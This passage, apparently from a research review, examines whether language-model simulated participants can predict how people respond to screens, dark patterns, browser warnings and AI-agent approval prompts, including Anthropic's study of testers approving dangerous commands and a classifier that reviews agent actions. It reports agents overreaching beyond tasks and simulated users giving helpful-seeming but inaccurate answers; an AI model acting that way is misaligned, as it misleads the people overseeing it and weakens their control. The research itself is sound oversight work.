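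Gröner and Chiou then ran a similar experiment with people. The learning version that used earlier edits as examples did not improve significantly across ten summaries. The other, which kept a running list of the user's preferences, did improve, but its eight users seemed only to be cutting sentences. It was also slower to load, which may have driven out the more committed participants. Gröner and Chiou concluded that learning from edits was not worth the extra computation.

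Their experiment had between 8 and 13 people using each version, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. It provides better evidence of how the simulated users differed from real ones. GPT-4o's revised summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 88 for people's. GPT-4o rewrote thoroughly and in a consistent style, which made its preferences easy to learn, whereas people often made only the smallest change needed.

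Of the 64 people who finished, Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, so the final sample of 30 leaves out less diligent people. Those exclusions are reasonable in a study of writing style. In a test of approval prompts, though, those 34 would be among the most important participants, because a prompt also has to work for people who rush through it.

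### Why simulated effects go wrong

Memorisation of published studies can't be the main reason for GPT-4's success. If it were, the model's record on old experiments would be little evidence of how well it predicts new ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and their colleagues tested for memorisation using studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation for these was 0.90 in the working paper and remained high in the published version. Memorisation doesn't explain the false positives either, since a model that had memorised the 156 scenario studies would have reproduced their null results too.

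Memorisation is still a concern for newer models. Hewitt told Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, that these models are harder to check because their training data includes more recent studies and some of them search the web. Researchers may need an archive of experiments that have never been online. A brand-new approval prompt has no published results to memorise, so its designer could wrongly trust a model whose good record came partly from memorisation.

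A second possible cause is that the model infers what the experiment is meant to show. For example, the wording of the prompt that warns a user that report.csv contains raw invoice rows makes it clear that refusal is the expected response, so a model trained to be helpful may refuse. Human participants also sometimes give the response they think researchers expect. Jacy Anthis, a researcher whom Miller interviewed, says one of the main problems with simulated participants is that they tend to give answers that seem helpful, whether or not they are accurate.

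If models guess the hypothesis, that would explain both the inflated effects and the false positives, but the evidence that they do is indirect. The null results in Cui and colleagues' collection come close to a test, because the original researchers presumably expected many of those effects, but low variation among the simulated answers could also have produced the false positives. GPT-5.2's response to "Inaccurate" labels is some evidence against guessing, because the purpose of the labels is obvious and the model still reacted to them about as much as people did. A better test would use several warnings that look helpful but that large human experiments have shown to have no effect. A model that guesses the hypothesis should still respond to them in the expected direction.

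The third cause is that models have more factual knowledge than the people they simulate. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*, simulated four well-known experiments from economics, the study of language, social psychology and research on the wisdom of crowds. In the last experiment, people estimate quantities they don't know exactly, so their guesses vary widely. Participants simulated by some models, including GPT-4, were far more accurate than people. Aher and colleagues called this a hyper-accuracy distortion.

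The distortion could bias a test of approval prompts in either direction. If simulated reviewers understand file paths and commands so well that they catch 98% of harmful requests with the old prompt, the new prompt can raise that rate by at most two percentage points, even if it would help real users a great deal. Alternatively, they may read every word, so that a sentence most people would skip changes their decisions and makes the new prompt look better than it is. Too much knowledge can't fully explain the distortion, though. Of the three models that Hoq and Weninger tested, the smallest was most strongly affected by the labels, and it is unlikely to have had the most knowledge about the headlines.

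### Choosing between two similar designs

The correlation of 0.85 comes from experiments on many topics, with both strong and weak treatments. Telling a strong treatment from a weak one is easier than choosing between two drafts of the same warning.

An idealised calculation shows how much easier. Suppose that the true effects of many treatments follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 5 points, that simulated effects have a correlation *r* with them, and that the simulation's errors for any two treatments are unrelated. If the true effects of two designs differ by *d* points, the chance that the simulation puts them in the right order is

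Φ( *r* · *d* / (σ · √(2(1 − *r*²))) ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 50%.

| True difference between the designs | Right order if *r* = 0.85 | Right order if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 99% | 79% |
| 5 points | 87% | 66% |
| 1 point | 59% | 53% |
| Two treatments picked at random | 82% | 67% |

A simulation with a correlation of 0.85 would put two random treatments in the right order 82% of the time. For two drafts only a point apart, that falls to 59%, which is close to chance. More simulated participants wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the simulated effects have no sampling noise. A one-point mistake may not matter when the harm is small, but it could matter a lot for a prompt that millions of people see.

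The assumption that errors are unrelated may be too pessimistic. Two drafts that share most of their wording may also share most of the model's error, which would then cancel out in a comparison. But if the model overreacts to the sentence that distinguishes them, that error affects only one draft and could reverse their ranking.

A megastudy tests many treatments at once against the same outcome, much as a design team might test 20 versions of a warning. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* reports lower correlations between predicted and measured effects in 15 megastudies, which covered 606 effects, than in the 70 survey experiments. The similarity of the treatments may not be the only reason, since the megastudies may have differed in other ways. The predictions were still about as good as the pooled forecasts of experts, so experts evidently find it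 hard to predict these differences too.

Bickley reports that the model's predictions and human forecasts were more accurate combined than either was alone. A team could therefore rank the drafts itself before looking at the simulated ranking, then average the two. Hewitt told Miller that he would simulate a new message about climate or vaccines before testing it on people, and would use the results to "augment my intuition". He thinks trust in the model matters less when it only helps choose which versions to test.

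## Can simulated participants stand in for people using a screen?

Someone using a website has to notice a button before pressing it, and may press it without reading the text beside it. In the surveys and most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave the model the text and asked for a response, so they didn't test what it would notice or read on a screen. What people notice matters a good deal in a consent dialog or an approval prompt, so a simulated participant has to take in the screen roughly as people do and click roughly where they would.

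### An agent that shops and then gives an interview

*UXAGENT* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which simulated participants use a live website. A researcher supplies one example persona and the mix of ages, incomes and other traits that the test needs, and a language model writes the other personas. An agent plays each persona and is given a goal, such as buying a jacket. UXAgent reduces every page to simplified text that keeps the visible words, links, buttons and input boxes. The agent notes what is on the page, plans a step, and then clicks, types, clears a box, goes back or leaves. Meanwhile, a slower process adds reflections to a memory that these faster steps draw on. The reflections include stray thoughts meant to imitate a wandering mind. Afterwards the researcher can replay the session or question the agent in a chat window, where it answers from its persona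 and its memory of the session.

In a trial, 60 agents tried to buy a jacket in an imitation online shop. Forty-five bought one, and the average session took about nine steps. Five user-experience researchers then each spent 40 minutes reviewing the results as if they had run the study. They rated the interviews highest, at an average of 4.8, and realism at 3.0.

These ratings show that five researchers found the material useful for planning a study. They don't show whether real shoppers would have behaved the same way, a comparison Lu and colleagues acknowledge they did not make. Most of the researchers noticed that non-binary agents bought less often than the others. One suspected that the shop had few unisex clothes, and found a session in which a non-binary agent searched for a unisex jacket, opened a women's jacket and left without buying anything. Lu and colleagues treat this as proof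 of the researcher's hunch. But the session could just as well reflect how the model portrays non-binary shoppers, and nobody could tell which explanation is right without data from human shoppers.

Later systems have added checks, but these don't always compare simulated participants with real users. In *Grounding Persona-Driven Usability Simulation in Established Standards*, Touir, Ktata and Soui used a supervising agent to confirm that each reported problem really occurred on the screen. Across 45 interface prototypes, experts had also found 75% of the usability-standard breaches reported without this agent and 91% of those reported with it. Li and colleagues, who developed MatrAIx, found that agents behaved as their personas prescribed in 366 of 400 trials. But an agent that follows an instruction to be impatient can still behave differently from impatient people.

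UXAgent's text version of the page also leaves out images, layout and styling. If an approval prompt has a large blue Allow button and a small grey link to the details, the agent receives them as two entries in a list. *Avenir-UX* (2026) adds vision to a similar system for this reason.

### Where people click first

A first-click test, one of the simplest ways to test a screen, shows people a picture of a page, gives them a task and records where they would click first. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic gathered twelve such tests that organisations had run for their own purposes, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks in total. Nine tests used desktop websites, two used mobile apps and one used diagrams. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 take each test with the same instructions and images.

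In the main version, the model simulated all the participants at once. It received a description of the group, such as the spread of ages and education, and returned the number of participants who would click each element. The distribution of simulated clicks differed significantly from the human one in 53% of tasks (24 of 45). The model's most-clicked element matched the human participants' in 71% of tasks (32 of 45), so a team that only wanted to know which element people would click most would have got the wrong answer in the other 29%.

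Simulated clicks were also less varied. Kuric and colleagues measured variety with normalised entropy, which is 0 if everybody clicks the same element and 1 if the clicks are spread evenly over all of them. If *p*ᵢ is the share of clicks on element *i* and there are *k* elements, it is

−(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ) / ln *k*.

The average was 0.61 for people and 0.43 for the model. A hypothetical page with four elements shows what a difference of about that size can hide.

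| Element | Clicks by 100 people | Clicks by 100 simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct button | 72 | 85 |
| Misleading link | 18 | 5 |
| Search box | 5 | 5 |
| Help | 5 | 5 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.61 | 0.42 |

Both groups mostly choose the correct button, but nearly a fifth of the people follow the misleading link. Designers run these tests to find problems like this, yet in the simulation the link looks no worse than the search box. Kuric and colleagues saw the same pattern in the real tests. The model usually gave the overwhelming majority of clicks to one element, which was always related in meaning to the task, even when it was the wrong answer. It often left out elements that many people had clicked. For example, it mostly missed the mistakes people made when they confused similar labels.

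The team then changed the set-up to see whether the match would improve.

| Set-up | Tasks with significantly different clicks | Entropy (people: 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 playing the described sample | 53% | 0.43 |
| Same, with a lower temperature | 53% | 0.45 |
| Same, choosing only among the likeliest words | 62% | 0.45 |
| Same, with no description of the sample | 53% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning | 44% | 0.54 |
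| GPT-4.1 playing one persona at a time | 96% | 0.02 |

Neither describing the sample nor the two sampling settings made a significant difference to the clicks. The newer reasoning model, GPT-5.2, produced more variety but did not improve significantly on the other click measures. Kuric and colleagues report that its entropy still differed significantly from people's, but their test statistic (*z* = −1.63) falls short of the usual threshold.

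Having the model play one persona at a time did far worse. The simulated participants together chose an average of only 1.16 different elements per task, so nearly all of them clicked the same thing regardless of age, education or personality. The same all-or-nothing guessing makes simulated survey answers vary too little, and systems such as UXAgent, which run one persona per session, may have this problem too. Having the model play a crowd partly hides the problem, because the model can then make up a plausible spread of clicks.

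The answers to follow-up questions also give reason to doubt interviews with simulated users. When asked whether they had noticed an important piece of information, simulated participants tended to say yes. Some complained about slow loading, though they had seen only a still image. If a designer asked them whether they had noticed a warning, they might say yes even if people would miss it.

The models had some help in this study because they chose from a written list of click areas, which included everything real participants had clicked, along with other prominent elements. A team testing a new screen would have no human clicks to build such a list from, so models might do worse. But a written list also makes every element equally easy to find, which may have kept the models from using the layout as people do.

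All three authors work for the research arm of UXtweak, a company that sells user testing, and the twelve studies came from its platform. They declare no competing interests, but the company would lose business if simulated users worked well. They also conclude that models can't be relied on for more complex behaviour, but they did not test this, so their data support it less well than the finding about first clicks. The 71% would be easier to interpret next to a human benchmark, such as how often two halves of the same sample share a favourite.

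### Nine dark patterns on real websites

A dark pattern is a design that steers users against their own interest, such as a pre-ticked box for a paid protection plan. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and AI agents avoid dark patterns. Its code inserts nine kinds of dark pattern into live pages on 55 real websites as the browser loads them. Each of its 313 tasks leads the user past one dark pattern.

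The 29 human participants thought they were in a simulated shopping study, and each completed 10 to 20 tasks. Afterwards, 25 of them said they believed the dark patterns came from the websites. Five agents also attempted the benchmark: one from OpenAI, one from Anthropic, and the open-source agent Browser Use running on three different models.

People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The table breaks this down by pattern.

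| Dark pattern | People's avoidance rate | Agents' avoidance rates |
|---|---|---|
| False hierarchy (the option the site prefers stands out) | 100% | 95–100% |
| Forced action (an optional step looks compulsory) | 92% | 83–92% |
| Fake social proof (invented popularity) | 91% | 93–94% |
| Pop-up ad | 86% | 66–100% |
| Confirm shaming (the refusal button is worded to cause guilt) | 85% | 83–97% |
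| Disguised ad (an advert looks like part of the page) | 60% | 45–84% |
| Trick wording (such as double negatives) | 47% | 34–52% |
| Preselection (the site has already ticked an option) | 44% | 13–37% |
| Hidden information (a fee appears only after a click) | 18% | 8–15% |

The same three patterns were hardest for both people and agents, so a designer who had tested only agents would have identified them correctly. Guo and colleagues found no significant overall difference among the people and the five agents (*p* = 0.18). The differences did vary by pattern (*p* < 0.001), but none of the 135 pairwise differences on individual patterns was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

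That is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds, because each rate is based on only about 30 trials. People avoided preselection in 44% of trials, and Browser Use with Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided it in 13%. Taken alone, that 31-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 51 points. Chance has probably exaggerated it, because it is the table's largest gap between people and an agent, but the study can't rule out differences that would matter to a designer. To show that people and agents are alike, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest gap they could ignore and run enough trials to show that the real gap is smaller.

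### The same score for different reasons

Some agents avoided dark patterns because of how they received the page. Browser Use gets a screenshot with boxes around the elements it can click, plus some of the page's code. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents get only a plain screenshot. Some pop-up ads had a close button that was hard to see, but Browser Use's screenshot had a box around it. Browser Use avoided between 93% and 100% of pop-up ads, while the OpenAI and Anthropic agents each avoided 66%.

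The boxes seem to have made disguised ads harder to avoid. Browser Use avoided 45% to 69% of them, depending on the model, while the other two agents avoided 84%. On the Starbucks site, for example, the box around a fake checkout button left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. A team testing an approval prompt could likewise get opposite results depending on whether its agent's software put the warning text inside the box with the Allow button.

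Several people told Guo and colleagues that they dismissed pop-ups quickly or by reflex, and one said their "automatic instinct, even if it's good for me, is to close it". That reflex counts as a success when the pop-up is an advert, but as a failure when it warns that report.csv contains raw invoice rows. An agent that reads every pop-up may do much better than people on such warnings, so similar scores on adverts don't imply similar scores on warnings.

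The study also did not simulate a user's decision to approve or refuse an agent's request. The OpenAI agent often stopped to request confirmation, and since it had no user, Guo and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, reply, with instructions to say yes to permission requests. If the agent asked before accepting something a dark pattern had added, GPT-5-mini would have told it to go ahead. Supervising an agent also differs from shopping in person, and *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tests the two as separate conditions.

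Guo and colleagues suggest that agents can be a useful proxy for people like their participants, at least in early tests, and advise checking the results against human data. Those participants were mostly well educated, with a median age of 25 and a maximum of 37. Guo and colleagues cite research in which older and less educated people were more susceptible to dark patterns.

The agents also weren't simulating people, because they had no personas and were just trying to finish the shopping. Their scores happened to be close to the human scores, but nothing in their design keeps them close. If a later model gets better at spotting tricks, its score will rise while the human score stays the same.

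### Why the two studies point different ways

*What Would GPT Click* and *SusBench* measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Kuric and colleagues compared how clicks were spread across many elements, so a model could fail by getting the second and third most popular choices wrong. Guo and colleagues recorded only whether each dark pattern worked. A dark pattern can work equally often on two groups even if they look at the page differently and make different mistakes.

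Sample size also affects whether a study detects a difference between people and simulated participants. In the invented four-element example, 72% of people and 85% of simulated participants click the correct button. With 30 trials in each group, that 13-point gap is about 1.2 standard errors, which is not significant. With 300 in each group, it is nearly 4 standard errors, and any ordinary test would detect it. The first-click tests by Kuric and colleagues had an average of 286 human participants each, so a difference they would have reported could easily have gone unnoticed in *SusBench*.

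The tasks also differed, since GPT-4.1 had to predict the behavior of a crowd, including its errors, while the shopping agents had to do a task well. The two results are compatible because a competent agent can fall for about as many tricks as a young adult does, and a model can still be poor at predicting where a varied group of people will click.

### Other comparisons on the same screens

A second comparison of people and agents on dark patterns had very different results. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) used 600 generated tasks and 100 from real websites. On the generated tasks, dark patterns steered people 31% of the time and agents 60% to 79% of the time. On the real websites, the figures were 33% for people and 55% to 71% for agents.

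People gave in to about a third of the dark patterns in both *SusBench* and *DECEPTICON*, but the agents' rates were roughly twice as high in *DECEPTICON*. The two studies used different sets of patterns, so the similarity between the human rates may be partly coincidence. Both studies tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so the choice of model can't explain the difference in the agents' rates. When the pattern was a false or misleading sign of popularity, agents gave in less than 10% of the time in *SusBench* and at least 60% of the time in *DECEPTICON*.

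Cuvin and colleagues had an agent attempt each generated task and used the results to make the dark patterns harder. This may have favoured tricks that work on agents, but they ran only one round to limit the effect, and a large gap remained on the real websites. The software that connects the model to the browser also differed. Whatever the cause, the close match between people and agents in *SusBench* did not hold for another set of dark patterns.

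Results also depend on the choice of agent. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested several agents on 88 scenarios. The two most susceptible, Skyvern and Browser Use, fell for the dark patterns about 70% of the time and were also among the best at completing tasks. A less capable agent may seem to resist dark patterns only because it fails before reaching them.

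Simulated participants only partly match people's behavior on ordinary pages. *UXSim* (2026) showed agents the same search results that people had seen. Its best agent scored 0.521, where 1 is a perfect match, and an older statistical model of clicking scored 0.464. The score combines the share of simulated clicks that people also made with the share of people's clicks that the simulation reproduced.

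*Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) tested models on the cognitive walkthrough, a method in which a reviewer works through an app step by step to find where a newcomer would get stuck. The models navigated the apps well but did not behave like people doing the same exercise. The prompt may have contributed, because it seems to have led the model to pick the step most likely to succeed and so explore less. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) tries to reduce such mismatches by training agents on human data.

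A simulator that matches people on single clicks may not match them over a whole session, since one unusual click leads to a page that a person might never have opened. *UserArena* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, therefore tests whether a simulator can predict a real user's next action separately from how it behaves when it runs a session by itself. It also checks whether groups of simulated users differ in the ways real groups do, and whether sessions end as real ones do.

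Predicting A/B test results is the closest test of whether simulated participants can help a designer choose between two screens. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. *SimGym* (2026) sends agents to live online shops and concludes that they can reliably predict such results. Hut and Masoero (2026) were more cautious in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, after trying to predict the results of 67 past comparisons of marketing designs. They based each of 1,000 simulated customers on a real customer from the original experiment, described both versions to the simulated customer, and asked whether it would click.

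The simulation got the direction of the effect right about 70% of the time. Repeating the actual experiment would give the same direction only 69% of the time, because most of the real effects were so small. But always predicting an improvement would have been right 57% of the time, and the simulation also tended to predict improvements, so its score may reflect that tendency more than an ability to tell designs apart. It also overestimated the size of the effects, typically by several times. When Hut and Masoero used it to sort designs into launch, reject or no clear result, it agreed with the real experiments 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Both work at Amazon, which would benefit greatly from a working simulator, so their doubts carry some weight.

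## How do people respond to warnings, consent dialogs and approval prompts?

The tests so far mostly involved people who wanted something from the page they were on. A warning, consent dialog or approval prompt interrupts people who are busy with something else, and many of them just want to dismiss it. Researchers in usable security, which studies how people deal with security features, have measured these reactions for about twenty years. A simulated participant would have to reproduce the behaviour they found.

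### Ignored permissions and heeded warnings

In 2011, after a user pressed "Download", an Android phone listed the permissions the app requested, and the user could accept them all or cancel the installation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% did not know that permissions existed. Reading the list wouldn't always have helped, because only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions let an app do.

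Felt and colleagues based their study on a model in which a person must notice a warning and keep looking at it, understand it, believe it, care about the risk, and then act. If one step fails, the later ones make no difference. Most of the Android users they studied failed at the first step, which a text-only simulation leaves out.

People may also remember themselves as more careful than they were. Most of the survey respondents said they had decided against an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the laboratory participants could describe such an occasion in detail. The two groups answered in different settings, so the comparison is rough. Still, a simulated participant that matched the survey answers perfectly might be more careful than real users when installing apps.

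Habit can reverse the effect of a change in wording. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Polite requests, and buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary, lowered the rate of consent, the opposite of what earlier findings in social psychology would have predicted. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of software licence agreements have trained people to accept anything that looks like one, so fewer people accept automatically when a dialog looks less like a licence.

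Later work on cookie banners also found that design had a large effect on people's choices. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website showed that a notice's position and the type of choice it offered changed how many people consented. In *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin found that people accept all cookies more than half the time even when the banner doesn't steer them. Putting an option behind an extra click led many people to choose one that was easier to reach.

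Users heed many browser warnings, although results like these gave them a reputation for ignoring every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed people during normal browsing. Users clicked through 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and phishing. When the browser could not verify a site's identity, they clicked through 33.0% of Firefox's warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's.

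Some of the gap between the browsers may come from how often each one repeats a warning. Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a site, but Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome she sees ten and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%, although she has made the same two choices. Approval prompts with a "don't ask again" button have the same problem, so a simulated approval rate can be compared with a human one only if researchers count repeated requests the same way in both.

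The browser data also cast doubt on laboratory studies. Earlier experiments on a similar Firefox warning had found click-through rates of 55% to 80%. In one of them, by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. A simulation that matched those laboratory rates would have overestimated how often people ignore the warning at home.

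### Getting used to a warning

Habituation is the fall in attention to a prompt or warning as a person sees it repeatedly. The browser data show a sign of it. About half of the clicks through Chrome's most common kind of identity warning came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for a kind that appeared about a third as often. But the two kinds also gave users different information, so frequency may not be the only reason for the difference.

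Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured habituation directly. According to the theory they tested, the brain forms a model of a warning the first time a person sees it, compares later warnings with that model, and responds less when they match. Participants viewed warnings on each day of a working week while a scanner recorded their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes. Attention fell with repetition and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined over the week.

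In a three-week experiment, people installed apps on their own phones and saw permission warnings as they did so. They heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower among participants whose warnings kept changing appearance, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that slight changes in appearance led people to notice and heed warnings 20% more of the time.

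Habituation matters most when the content of a familiar prompt changes. In an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), which Vance and colleagues review, people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its content changed. Only 14% noticed the change at once. A user who has approved fifty emails to the auditor is in a similar position when the next one has report.csv attached. A simulated participant that answers each prompt in a fresh run has no earlier prompts to get used to.

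### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask a developer to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people review these requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

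The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its "auto mode" classifier, a language-model system that reviews actions in place of the user, and the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
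|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier's catch rate is also an early hint that a simulated reviewer built on a similar model might be far more vigilant than people.

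Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to swap in the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who saw it after 50 or more prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

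With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. A bigger worry is that the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no files of their own to lose and little idea of what was normal for the project. Both conditions would make people less careful, as the laboratory did in the browser studies, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The result is good evidence that hired testers miss most dangerous commands in an unfamiliar project, but developers protecting their own work might catch more.

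Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used the result to justify making auto mode the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the experiment gives a catch rate but no legitimate approval rate. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives both kinds of error for a version of the classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' everyday use and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. Anthropic concedes in the post that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully.

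### What happens in everyday use

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence about how carefully they review the prompts, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every request if few were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, but this doesn't show that they check plans more carefully for danger. They can also reject a plan because they want a different feature or a simpler solution.

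Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. These sessions came from real projects, unlike those in the tester study. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some time bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user's part in the problem was automatic approval. People mostly post such reports when something has gone wrong, so these counts don't measure how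 risky automatic approval is.

A prompt can fail even if nobody answers it wrongly. Suppose users catch more harmful requests with design B than with design A, but B takes longer to read, so some users turn prompts off. If participants in a test could only allow or refuse each request, design B would look like an improvement even if it left users less safe overall.

### How much a better prompt helps

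The Anthropic experiment tested people with one kind of prompt, while Hossain and colleagues, whose invoice example supplied designs A and B, compared four. Their 80 volunteers each used one interface to make 12 decisions, for a total of 960. The first interface briefly described the action, and the second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence.

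| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 points from the first interface to the last, and 22.5 of those points came from giving people more information. The evidence that organising that information around its consequence helps is weaker. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the full log. The 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so there may be no difference. Legitimate approvals also fell at each step, so people may have become a little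 more suspicious of everything.

The ledger did not help with the hardest cases, in which a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the ledger. The counts are small, but one sentence about the consequence may not be enough when the agent has copied data from file to file.

Even with the brief description, these volunteers caught 45% of harmful requests, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. That gap is as large as the one between the worst and best interfaces in the table. The direction is surprising because a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than an invoice file with the wrong contents. The most likely reason is that the volunteers had no task besides reviewing, and half of the requests they reviewed were harmful. The people and requests also differed, so we can't say how much each difference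 contributed. But a designer who simulates the prompt without the surrounding work could easily predict the wrong catch rate.

Reading time raises the same problem. At the median speeds in the table, someone who gets 50 prompts a day would spend about 14 minutes reading brief descriptions or 28 reading the ledger. Volunteers in a 20-minute study will spend that long on each prompt, but a busy developer might not. Nearly half of the Chrome users who clicked through an identity warning did so within 1.5 seconds, barely enough time to read the title. Someone clicking that fast would get little use from the extra information in the ledger.

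### Setting rules in advance

If repeated prompts wear people out, one remedy is to let them decide once. Yan tested this in the simulated-day study, whose 113 participants had no software background. The agent took 11 actions that the user's tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and prompted participants about the rest. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

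| Permission design | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Automatic review first | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from automatic review was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

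Participants settled few decisions in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved most of the requests they received, and manually approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action without stopping any required one, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". Deferring the decision was reasonable because they didn't know what would come up that day.

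The reason they approved so much is less clear. The rule-writers who saw a prompt had not already chosen "never", so they may have been more permissive to begin with. That could only be part of the explanation, because even counting the actions covered by "never", 60% of overreaching actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Habituation doesn't fit, since the rule-writers saw fewer prompts. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment can't test that because the designs differed in several ways at once.

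Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so a survey of how real or simulated users felt would have missed the difference in protection. The simulated day took only about 11 minutes, and nobody's real money or messages were at risk. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among the 94 people originally assigned.

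### What makes people more or less careful

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports how practitioners said they handle permission requests in their own work, based on 18 interviews and a later survey of other practitioners. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and the researchers did not check what they actually did.

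Their accounts and the experiments point to six influences on how people respond. A test that omits one may get the wrong approval rate, whether its participants are human or simulated.

- Repetition makes people less careful. A third of the practitioners surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee explained that the requests had all looked similar and "I stopped caring". In another experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it by a factor of three.
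- A competing main task takes attention away from the prompt. People use an agent to get work done faster, and one interviewee complained that careful review defeats that purpose "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".
- Time pressure can end review altogether. An interviewee with three hours left to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything", and planned to test the result afterwards instead.
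- Missing context can defeat even a careful reader. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code at all.
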